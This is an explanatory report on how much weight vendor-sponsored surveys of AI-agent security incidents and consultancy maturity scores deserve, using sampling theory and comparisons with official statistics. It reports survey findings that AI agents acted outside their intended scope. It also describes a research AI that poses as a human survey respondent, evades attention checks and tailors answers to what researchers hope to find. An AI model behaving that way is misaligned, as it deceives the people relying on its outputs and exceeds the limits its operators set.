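# How much weight vendor-sponsored surveys and maturity models deserve as evidence of AI risk

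## What vendor surveys and maturity models are, and how evidence is weighed

A vendor survey is a survey that a company runs or pays for when that company sells something the findings could help to sell. Surveys of this kind supply many of the figures that people quote about how often artificial intelligence goes wrong inside organisations, and the figures disagree. In 2026 they put the share of organisations that had a security incident with an AI agent in the past year anywhere from 47%, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), to 88%, suspected incidents included, according to Gravitee (2026). (An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision.)

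Figures like these are relevant to AI deployment risk, meaning the chance and size of harms such as data leaks, unauthorised actions and financial loss when organisations use AI systems. The capabilities that the most advanced models might one day have are a separate subject with its own evidence.

A survey's sponsor is whoever pays for it, even if another body's name is on the cover. The 47% figure comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security. But Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Consultancies count as vendors too, since they sell advice on the problems their surveys describe.

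A maturity model sorts organisations into ordered levels by the practices they follow, an idea that AI consultants took from software engineering. The consultancy McKinsey uses one with four levels. At the first, an organisation has developed basic practices for responsible AI; at the second, it is integrating them; at the third, all the necessary practices are in place; and at the fourth, a comprehensive programme is fully running. McKinsey works out the level from survey answers, so its maturity scores are themselves vendor-survey results. The scores reflect what organisations report doing and don't show whether those with higher scores suffer less harm.

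### Other kinds of source

Official statistics come from government agencies, which usually draw their samples at random from a register of businesses or households, publish their methods and have no product to sell. Much of what researchers know about how fast computers spread, for example, comes from the US Current Population Survey. But agencies are slow, and may need years to settle on a question about a technology that changes every few months.

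Incident databases collect individual cases. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), draws on two of them. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions against a set threshold, and they recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers cases from news in many languages, and it counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Neither database has a denominator, so its counts can't be converted into a share of organisations. A rising count can mean more harm, more AI in use or more journalists covering the subject. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

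Product telemetry is data that a company's software records about what happens on its customers' systems. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), for example, describes findings that the security company Orca drew from more than 1,200 organisations on its platform. Telemetry does not rely on anyone's memory or candour, but the results depend on who buys the product and what it can detect, and the seller still decides which results to release.

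Survey findings can end up in incident databases. The OECD monitor's entry *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is based on an unnamed report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The monitor's automatic classifier filed the entry as a "hazard" because it described no specific incident, so any count of hazards in that database includes at least one survey.

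### From commission to citation

Most vendor surveys reach the public by a similar route, and an April 2026 report on AI agents shows the early stages. Token Security, which sells software that finds AI agents on a company's systems and controls what they can reach, commissioned and financed a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance. The two organizations wrote the questionnaire together. The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026, collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals, and analyzed them itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) disclosed all of this in the press release, and many publishers disclose less.

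Other sponsors hire a research firm to find respondents. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they use, hired Opinion Matters, which surveyed 750 technology executives in the United States and Britain. AlphaSights questioned 150 decision-makers for the *Survey* (2026) from Okta, which sells identity software.

A questionnaire produces dozens of percentages, and someone has to choose one for the headline. The headline of the Token Security release is that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", the claim closest to what the company sells. The body of the release reports that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents at some point in the past year. That is a different claim, because an agent that someone has discovered is no longer unknown.

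Gravitee also had to calculate its headline number. Its release starts from 3 million agents at large firms, of which 47% are "not actively monitored and not secured", and concludes that more than 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue". But 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million, and treating unmonitored agents as at risk of going rogue is Gravitee's own inference. A second release, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), got a new headline by splitting what appears to be the same set of 750 interviews by industry. Readers can't see the results that a sponsor chooses not to publish.

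The press then repeats the number. On the day of the Token Security release, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) repeated the stronger version of the claim, though it gave the sponsor and sample size in the second paragraph. *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts*, in the trade magazine Security Management, listed five takeaways from a survey that the software company OpenText sponsored and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out. Neither article hides anything, but a reader who sees only the headline, or a later article that quotes only the headline, gets just the percentage.

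Survey findings can end up in reference works, and one McKinsey survey is easy to trace there. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on about 500 organisations that the firm surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. The average maturity score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, and roughly 8% of organisations reported an AI incident.

The responsible AI chapter of the AI Index repeats both numbers but changes some details. McKinsey dates its two survey rounds 2025 and 2026, while the Index dates them 2024 and 2025. One sentence in the Index gives the 2025 average as 2.3, "up from 2 in 2025", which is plainly a slip. The chapter also says that the AI Index and McKinsey conducted the survey together, whereas McKinsey's account mentions only McKinsey. The Index lists all four McKinsey authors as contributors to the chapter, so the collaboration is disclosed, but the supplier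 of the data also contributed to the chapter that reports it.

From the Index the figures travelled on with a university's name attached:

- Burges Salmon, a British law firm, repeated the maturity average, "up from 2 in 2025" included.
- MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's briefing, credited the survey to "McKinsey and Stanford University".
- IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, told readers that AI-specific governance roles had expanded by 17% in a year. The Index's chart shows something else: the share of organisations that give such roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. The Index's own summary had already turned this into roles that "grew 17%", most likely because somebody took the new level for a growth rate.

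A better-known McKinsey number appears in the Index both with and without its qualifier. In the economy chapter, Stanford HAI put AI adoption at "88% of surveyed organizations", but in the opening pages it wrote that "organizational adoption reached 88%", as if of organisations in general. The number comes from McKinsey's yearly survey of AI use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered the latest round online, and that McKinsey weighted each answer by the country's share of world GDP. That adjusts for where respondents live but does not make them typical of the organisations in their country.

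These errors are mostly small, and the 8% and 2.3 figures are correct. But the errors make it harder for readers to know who surveyed whom, and why. Stanford HAI says governments rely on the Index, so people discussing policy can mistake a consultancy's figure for a university's.

### How far a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, tells a reader how much a new piece of evidence should count. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean 50%. Odds of 4 to 1 mean four chances in five, or 80%. The rule is a single multiplication:

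odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose a battery warning light comes on in 80% of cars with a failing battery and 20% of cars with a sound one. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. Before looking at the dashboard, a driver thinks the battery is as likely as not to be failing, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the light is on, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 1, and the probability of a failing battery rises from 50% to 80%. Counting cars gives the same result. Among 100 cars with failing batteries and 100 with sound ones, the light comes on in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, so 80 of the 100 cars with the light on have a failing battery.

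Knowing that the light nearly always comes on when the battery is failing doesn't help the driver without also knowing how often it comes on when nothing is wrong. For vendor surveys, this second percentage is the hard one to find, because it requires estimating what the sponsor would have published if the problem were small.

A survey figure can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is the random variation that comes from asking some people and not others, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With a truly random sample of 400, a result near 50% will usually land within about five percentage points of the truth; with 1,600, it will usually land within about two and a half. Bias is error in the same direction every time, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy. The average of a thousand readings from that scale is still three kilos too high. Likewise, a larger sample doesn't correct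 for a loaded question or an unusual set of respondents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys, with 445 and 418 responses, produced incident figures of 47% and 65%. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on each would have been under five points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Some of it could be real change between the first survey in autumn 2025 and the second in January 2026. The rest must come from differences in who answered or in what the analysts asked and counted.

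A biased source can still be useful. Someone who knows that their scale reads about three kilos heavy can subtract three to estimate their weight. Someone who doesn't know the size of the error can still tell whether they are gaining weight, as long as the error stays the same. Surveys can easily fail to meet that condition. McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use three times since 2017, as Tinkoff and colleagues note under their chart, so its adoption figures from different years measure somewhat different things.

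The same holds for yes-or-no evidence. An over-sensitive warning light might come on in 90% of cars with a failing battery and 45% of cars with a sound one. The ratio is now 2, so when the light comes on, the probability of a failing battery rises from 50% to only 67%. The light stays off in 10% of cars with a failing battery and 55% of cars with a sound one, so when it stays off, the probability falls from 50% to about 15%. When a source tends to raise alarms, an alarm from it is weak evidence and the absence of one is strong evidence, provided the reader knows roughly how strong that tendency is.

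But a light wired to stay on permanently shines whatever the state of the battery, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. In the same way, a source that would report the same thing whether or not a claim were true has no weight as evidence for that claim, however many people it surveyed. For example, the law firm would have reprinted McKinsey's 2.3 whether or not the score was sound, so a reader who already has McKinsey's figure learns nothing more about AI maturity from the reprint.

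The likelihood ratio depends on both the report and the claim, so one survey can be evidence for one claim and not for another. Gravitee surveyed 750 technology executives who had plenty to say about their AI agents, which is fair evidence that large firms in the United States and Britain are using agents. Whether the survey is also evidence that most such firms have had an incident depends on how likely Gravitee would have been to publish a figure like 88% if the true share were 20%. If that is almost as likely as it would be with a true share of 80%, the ratio is close to 1.

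## Who answers the survey

A survey's target population is the full set of organisations or people that it claims to describe, such as all large companies in the United States. The gap between the survey's figure and the true figure for that population has three parts:

total error = sampling error + nonresponse error + response error

Sampling error is random noise that shrinks as the sample grows. Nonresponse error arises when the organisations that reply differ from those that ignored the invitation. Response error arises when respondents answer inaccurately because they misread the question, don't know the answer or would rather not admit the truth. The margin of error that publishers print beside a result covers only sampling error.

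Some organisations are never invited because they aren't on the researchers' list. Statisticians call this coverage error. It distorts results in much the same way as nonresponse, so it is simplest to treat the two together.

Suppose 10% of firms had an AI incident last year. A research company invites 1,000 firms to take a survey, and 100 of them had an incident. Those firms have something to report, so half of them reply, while only a tenth of the other 900 do. The company receives 50 replies from firms with an incident and 90 from firms without one, which puts the incident rate at about 36%. That is more than three times the true rate, even though the invited firms were representative and everyone told the truth.

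With 140 replies, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about eight points. If the company invited 100,000 firms instead, it would get 14,000 replies and the margin would fall below one point, but the figure would still be 36%.

Odds make the calculation shorter:

odds in the survey = true odds × (reply rate of affected firms ÷ reply rate of other firms)

If 10% of firms are affected and those firms are five times as likely to reply, the odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9 in the survey, so about 36% of respondents are affected. Only the ratio of the two reply rates matters, so rates of 5% and 1% would produce the same figure as 50% and 10%. A low response rate therefore allows for a large bias but doesn't prove that there is one.

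The bias can also lower the reported incident rate, because a firm's lawyers may forbid staff to discuss an incident. If 10% of firms had an incident, and 5% of those firms and 10% of the others replied, the survey would show an incident rate of about 5%.

Nonresponse can inflate a survey's incident rate if affected organisations are more likely than others to answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey found that 65% of respondents had had an incident with an AI agent. If affected organisations were twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 48%; if they were five times as likely, it would be 27%. To turn a true share of 20% into Gravitee's 88%, affected firms would have to be 29 times as likely to answer, which is hard to believe. If the true share is that low, something else must also have raised the figure, such as Gravitee's decision to count suspected incidents.

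### Why a large sample does not cure selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far an unrepresentative sample goes wrong. For the average of any set of answers, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the true answers vary across the population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely whether people reply is related to what their true answer is, across the population. It is zero if people who would say yes are as likely to reply as people who would say no, and positive if the yes group is more likely to reply.

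If we treat the 1,000 invited firms in the example above as the population, f is 0.14, σ is 0.3 and ρ is about 0.35. Multiplying 0.35 by 2.48 (the square root term) and by 0.3 gives 0.26, which matches the survey's 26-point overestimate.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample was obtained. It assumes the recorded answers are true, so it doesn't account for response error.

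Random selection works because what a firm would say has no effect on its chance of being in the sample, which keeps ρ very close to zero. Meng compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ near zero, and collecting more answers in the same way doesn't change it.

From the same formula Meng derived an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen respondents who would give an equally accurate result. It is approximately

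effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

If the 1,719 respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey of AI use came from a population of one million organisations, and the correlation (ρ) between answering the survey and the answer given were 0.005, they would carry about as much information as 69 respondents chosen at random. This figure is f / (1 − f) multiplied by 1 / ρ², where f is the fraction of the population that responded, or about 0.00172 × 40,000.

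A correlation as small as 0.005 can distort the result this much because so few organisations answer. If half of the million would truthfully say yes, 963 of them reply, along with 756 of those that would say no. The first group is only about a quarter more likely to answer, but the survey reports 56% instead of 50%. A random sample of 69 would typically have a six-point error, whereas the usual formula gives a margin of about two and a half points for 1,719 respondents.

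Both the million and the 0.005 are assumptions, so 69 is not an estimate of how good McKinsey's survey is. Meng found a correlation of about 0.005 among Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, were about as informative as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election result was known. ρ can't be calculated from the answers alone, because the data include only people who replied.

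### A test against vaccination records

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had had a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected the actual numbers from the states. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

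In 2021, three surveys estimated how many American adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, run by Facebook and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos collected only about 1,000 per round. By mid-May the Facebook estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high, while the Axios–Ipsos estimate was off by about four. According to Bradley and colleagues, a week of Facebook responses in April was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

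Part of the explanation is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the totals match a chosen population. The Facebook team weighted by age and gender but not by education or race, and their respondents included too many white people and graduates, groups with higher vaccination rates. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and it was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers measure, so it can miss other differences between graduates who answer a survey and graduates who don't.

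Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Ipsos answers by age and gender alone, as the Facebook team did, the overestimate was about two points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time.

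The two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading, because their errors were only a few percentage points in January and grew over the following months. A reader who assumed the error was constant would have been misled about the trend. Bradley and colleagues point out that the bias can grow even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. At first, eligibility decided who got a vaccine. Later it was mostly personal choice, and the people who choose to get vaccinated may also be the people who choose to answer surveys. The bias could grow in the same way in an annual survey of AI use or AI incidents.

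Surveys in Germany had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them the error was too large to be explained by chance, and 24 of those 29 overestimated the rate. Neither a small sample nor an official sponsor guarantees quality. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC's figure. The Census Bureau ran one of the surveys that did worst.

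### How many firms use AI?

For AI in organisations, a similar comparison is best made on adoption, because official bodies measure it too. Their figures for late 2025 differ widely. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 18% of US firms used AI, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives gave 78%. A McKinsey survey from a few months earlier reported 88%.

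These figures count different things. Allen (2026) explains the first two in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment, so its 78% estimates the share of the workforce whose employers use AI, and the bank counts for far more than the bakery. McKinsey's 88% is the share of respondents who said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function.

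Large firms use AI more, so the choice of weights changes the result. The table combines the size distributions in Allen's note with AI use by firm size from later Census surveys. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by the software developer Willison (2026), charts the AI-use data. Willison's figures are averages of the six surveys up to early October 2026. The table's figure for the smallest size class is the unweighted average of four narrower classes.

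| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of Atlanta Fed respondents | Firms using AI (Census, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |
| **AI use with these weights** | **23%** | **34%** | **30%** | |

Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the size classes' AI use, weighted by the shares in that column. The same answers put AI use at 23% when firms are the unit and 34% when employees are. A survey whose respondents had the same mix of sizes as the Atlanta Fed's would give 30% if it counted them all equally.

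*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by each firm's employment. That 14-point increase suggests that weighting alone explains less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%, although Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the largest cause. The Atlanta Fed's data also suggest that weighting has a limited effect, because its figure is still 69% when every respondent counts equally.

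Differences in the questions explain some of the remaining gap. The Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, which can remind people of things they wouldn't otherwise have thought of as AI. Executives may also know more than whoever fills in the Census form, though Allen notes that only 10% or 11% of the Census respondents said they didn't know. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI, which would introduce response error.

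Nonresponse could affect the official figure as well. The Census Bureau sends each survey to about 200,000 firms it has chosen, and about 20,000 reply. The respondents roughly match the population of firms by size, with somewhat too few of the smallest. It is harder to check whether they match it in their attitude to AI.

#### A change of wording

The Census series also shows how much a question's wording can affect the result. Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, the adoption rate was about 10% at the end of the old series and about 18% in the first surveys of the new one.

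The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, which left a gap between the two series, so some of the rise could be real. But adoption had grown by only about four points in the year before the change, and three more months at that pace would have added about one. Most of the eight-point jump must come from the new question.

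The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. The form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results from a consultancy that sells AI services, gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old name and 24.2% for the first with the new one. The new name had little visible effect on the figure, whereas widening the range of activities that counted had nearly doubled it.

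#### What the gap says about sponsorship

The Census figure was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, while McKinsey's May and June survey put it at 89%. The gap is still more than 60 points, and a sceptical reader might attribute it to McKinsey's interest in selling advice on AI.

The Atlanta Fed's result gives good reason to doubt that explanation. The bank sells no AI products or advice, yet its equally weighted figure of 69% was 51 points above the Census Bureau's and only 19 below McKinsey's. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and also found that 69% of firms use AI. Some of these researchers work on the Atlanta Fed's survey, so the two results are not independent. Surveys of executives seem to produce high figures whoever pays for them, so much of the gap between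 a vendor's figure and an official one may have nothing to do with sponsorship.

McKinsey's sample makes a high figure likely anyway. In the 2026 survey, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while fewer than 1% of firms in the United States have 250 or more employees. The sample also includes many senior people. Among the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 654 were top executives and 195 had no management role.

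The mix of large and small organisations also affects the results for questions closer to risk. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations above the $1 billion line said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones. Large organisations supplied 36% of respondents, which gives an average of about 28%. If they had supplied 1%, the average would be 22%. That lower estimate holds only if the smaller organisations in the survey resemble smaller organisations in general, and a small firm with someone willing to fill in a McKinsey questionnaire about AI may be unusual.

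McKinsey weights responses by national GDP, but this does not correct for the size of the responding organisations or their interest in AI. It reports the number of replies but not the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate. It also reports that 552 people answered in both 2025 and 2026, and that their answers about changes in staff numbers matched those of the full sample. This is some evidence that the year-on-year changes are not simply the result of different people answering, though the repeat respondents could be unrepresentative in both years.

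Data on purchases can have the same problem. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that more than half of "all businesses" were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. The Census figure for AI use was then about 24%. The blog's number appears to come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software. If so, the businesses are Ramp's customers, who may well buy more software than most businesses.

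Allen advises choosing the survey that fits the question. The Census Bureau's is the best source for the share of businesses that use AI. The Atlanta Fed's gives a reasonable upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employers. For the share of workers who use generative AI at work, Allen recommends the Real-Time Population Survey, which put it at 41% in November 2025. Someone estimating AI deployment risk has to make the same choice. A regulator needs a count of firms to estimate how many businesses a new rule would affect, but estimating how many employees could paste confidential data into a chatbot requires a count of workers.

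### Respondents who are not what they seem

Surveys that use opt-in panels are less certain than these to be counting real people in real jobs. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay, rather than being drawn at random. Researchers use panels to reach people who are hard to find, such as security managers at large companies. Rarer respondents tend to be paid more per questionnaire, which makes it more tempting to claim the right job title. Respondents can often tell from the opening questions which answers lead to payment. The survey usually ends there for anyone who says they have nothing to do with AI security.

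The company supplying survey responses may be the one cheating. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New Hampshire announced charges against eight people linked to Op4G and Slice, two companies that sold survey responses to market researchers. The indictment alleged a scheme to bill clients $10 million for fraudulent data. According to prosecutors, the companies used people known as "ants" to fill in questionnaires while posing as genuine respondents. A sponsor and its research firm could therefore both act in good faith and still publish invented answers.

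In a November 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI system built to answer online surveys as if it were a person. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the education of the person it was imitating. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood also found that it could infer what a researcher hoped to show and give answers to match. This should worry anyone who relies on vendor surveys, because it is easy to guess what a company that sells AI security hopes to find.

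Westwood's experiment showed what such a system can do, but it did not measure how many are answering commercial surveys or test business panels in particular. Still, language models have improved since then, so a survey that relies on attention checks alone offers weak assurance that its respondents are human.

False respondents distort survey results most when the survey measures something rare. Suppose 2% of organisations had a certain kind of incident, and 5% of a survey's respondents are fakes who answer yes half the time. The result will be 4.4%, more than double the true rate. If the fakes always answer yes, perhaps because yes leads to more questions and more pay, the result will be 6.9%. For something that half of all organisations have experienced, the same fakes would shift the result by at most two and a half points.

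The best protection against impostors is to choose whom to invite before the survey begins. The Census Bureau picks firms from its own records and contacts them, and Ipsos recruited its panel by writing to postal addresses, so an impostor can't simply volunteer for either. When a vendor surveys a few hundred "IT and security professionals", readers need to know where those people came from and how anyone checked their jobs, and they can't learn either from the number of respondents.

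## What gets counted as an AI incident

Sampling, nonresponse and response error all separate a survey's figure from the true answer to the question it asked. Construct validity is the degree to which that question measures what people cite it for. If construct validity is poor, a survey can reach the right companies and get honest answers from all of them, but still produce a number that doesn't measure what the headline says it does.

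Publishers use the word "incident" for very different things. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) reported that four in five organisations had had an AI security "incident or vulnerability". On that wording, a company with a weakness that nobody exploited counts the same as one that lost its customer records. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. The survey found AI agent "insider risk" at 95% of companies, but a risk is something that might happen. Gravitee asked whether firms had "experienced or suspected" an incident, then announced that over 80% of firms in all major industries "are reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks".

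### The 2026 surveys side by side

The table below lists eight results on AI agents published in 2026. For Gravitee's December 2025 survey, CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quoted the question itself. For the other results, the table uses the publishers' descriptions, which may differ from what respondents read. These descriptions come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the Alliance's release on the Zenity-commissioned survey, AvePoint (2026), VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* and NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026).

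Two results come from press coverage. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers Gravitee's newer survey, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers one that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran for Cequence.

| Sponsor | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | Data protection and agent management software | 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI | "at least one agent-related security incident" | 88.4% |
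| Gravitee, December 2025 | Software for managing agents and APIs | 750 technology executives at US and UK firms with 250 or more employees | "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident" | 88% |
| Token Security, through the Cloud Security Alliance | Software that finds and controls agents | 418 IT and security professionals | "AI agent-related incidents" | 65% |
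| Cequence, as reported by Mascellino | API security and bot management | 202 technology and security leaders | agents "acted outside their intended scope" | 65% |
| VentureBeat | Technology news and research | 107 people at organisations with more than 100 employees | "a confirmed breach, or a near-miss caught before harm" | 54% |
| Gravitee, November 2026, as reported by DIGIT | Software for managing agents and APIs | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK | "experienced an AI agent-related security or privacy incident" | 52% |
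| Zenity, through the Cloud Security Alliance | Security software for agents | 445 IT and security professionals | "a security incident involving an AI agent" | 47% |
| NeuralTrust | Security software for agents | 160 security leaders | "at least one AI agent–related breach" | 20% |

Six of the results cover the past year. Mascellino gives no period for the Cequence result, and NeuralTrust's summary gives no period for its result. Other vendors' figures fall in the same range. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) reports on a poll by the software company ServiceNow, and *77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year* (2026) gives a figure from the email security company IRONSCALES.

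### Suspicions, near misses and checklists

Gravitee's two surveys suggest how much the word "suspected" can matter. The incident figure fell from 88% to 52% in under a year, even though, according to DIGIT, the share of organisations running more than 150 agents had more than doubled since April. A narrower question is the more likely explanation, though it is possible that more agents caused fewer incidents. DIGIT compares four other results with those from April but gives no earlier figure for incidents, which would make sense if the question had changed. The question may still have been the same, because Gravitee left out "suspected" when it described the old results in March and may have done so again.

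DIGIT reports that 58% of respondents to the newer survey had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, which is more than the 52% who had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Some of those revocations may have happened before that year, and others may have been precautions during attacks unrelated to agents.

Near misses make up more than half of two of the other totals. VentureBeat's 54% consists of 18% with a confirmed incident and 36% with a near miss, where someone caught the problem before it did harm. Cequence's 65% consists of 29% with a measurable impact on the organisation and about 36% with near misses. These two numbers must be shares of all respondents, because they add up to 65%. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) instead describes them as shares "of those" whose agents had gone out of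 scope, which would mean that only 19% of organisations had felt any impact.

The 88.4% total in AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) seems to depend heavily on the survey's checklist. It lists seven types of agent "breach" and counts any organisation that reports at least one, so respondents have several chances to say yes, as they do with the Atlanta Fed's list of AI technologies. The most common type, in which agents improperly exposed or retained sensitive data, affected 50.1%. One of the seven, insufficient logging, is a missing safeguard, but only 7.1% reported it, so it can't have added much to the total.

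AvePoint sometimes calls the 88.4% an "incident" rate and sometimes a "breach" rate. AvePoint's *Why Do 88% of Organizations Get Breached by AI Agents?* (2026) describes the 50.1% once as a share of all organisations and once as a share of those with a breach. If the second description is correct, the share of all organisations is 44%.

### Whose incidents, and over how long?

An organisation without AI agents can't have an agent incident, so a survey's incident rate depends on how many such organisations are in its sample. VentureBeat's sample had very few, since 54% reported an incident or near miss and 42% reported neither, leaving about 4% with no agents in production or no record of such events. In NeuralTrust's sample, 72% of organisations had implemented agents or were scaling them up. If all the breaches happened in that group, its rate was about 28%, compared with 20% across the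 whole sample.

Adjusting the figure to represent businesses in general lowers it instead, and by a much larger amount. The Census Bureau estimated that 25% of US firms were using some kind of AI in autumn 2026. Even if 47% of those firms had an agent incident, that would be only about 12% of all firms.

The number of agents matters too. In VentureBeat's survey, the rate was 49% at organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. A company with 10 agents then has an 18% chance of at least one incident. A company with 37, about the average CSO Online gives for Gravitee's first survey, has a 53% chance. As companies add agents, the share with an incident can therefore rise even if each agent gets safer.

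Asking about a longer period also raises the figure. The risk advisory firm Kroll (2026) found that 76% of organisations had had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years. If the risk was the same in both years and an incident in one didn't make an incident in the other more likely, the single-year figure would be 51%. If the same companies have incidents every year, it could be as high as 76%.

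The respondent's job probably affects the answers too, but these results don't show how much. A security analyst sees alerts that never reach the chief technology officer, who may hear about failures in departments the analyst doesn't cover. Gravitee surveyed senior technology executives, while about a quarter of VentureBeat's respondents didn't manage anyone. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask two people in different jobs at the same company the same question.

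McKinsey's figure of roughly 8% for AI incidents is far below most of the agent-incident figures in the table. Every agent incident is also an AI incident, so within any one group of organisations, the share with an AI incident must be at least as high as the share with an agent incident. Either respondents understood the question differently or the samples have little in common. McKinsey is also a vendor, so commercial sponsorship doesn't always produce a high number.

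### Two surveys from one publisher

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Zenity, published the 47% figure on 15 April. The Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), commissioned by Token Security, published the 65% figure five days later. The Alliance ran both surveys online and describes both sets of respondents as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations.

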